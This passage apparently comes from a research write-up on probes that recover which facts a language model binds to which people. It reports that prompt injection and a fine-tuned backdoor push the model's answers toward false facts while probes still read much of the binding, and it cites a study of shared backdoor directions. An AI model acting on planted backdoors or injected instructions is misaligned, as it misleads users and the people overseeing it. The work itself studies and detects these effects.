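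The table compares the facts in the model's answers with those the probes recovered. The score is the number of correct facts recovered divided by the number of distinct facts across the true and recovered lists. If one of six true facts is recovered with the wrong pairing, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text and attack | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simple sentences, prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
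| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Short stories, prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Under prompt injection, the probes recovered the facts almost as well as before, so the false answers did not come from missing bindings. The result for the backdoor is weaker. The probes scored 0.68, which means much of the binding was still readable, since a method that finds all six items but gets half the pairings wrong scores 3/9, or 0.33. But they recovered all six facts for only 9% of the texts, down from 26% before the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have damaged some of the facts or made them harder for the probes to read.

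Another study suggests that backdoors can act on behaviour more than on content. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that several backdoors shared a set of directions, which seemed to switch the model's mode of behaviour rather than represent the trigger or a particular concept. Some narrowly targeted backdoors didn't fit this pattern.

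The probes cover only a small, fixed set of facts, and the type of item always reveals the relation, since a country can only be where someone lives, so they don't test whether the model knows who helped whom. With three people, the matching score no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. The approach may also be harder to apply when facts change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B's vector for the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in a story.

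Gender stereotypes, a natural correlation, gave a different result from prompt injection. Feng and colleagues used texts that state the genders of two people with different occupations, such as a nurse and a CEO. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the genders went against the stereotype, though the probes were much less biased. The researchers conclude that the stereotype affects both how the model binds gender to a person and how it answers afterwards.
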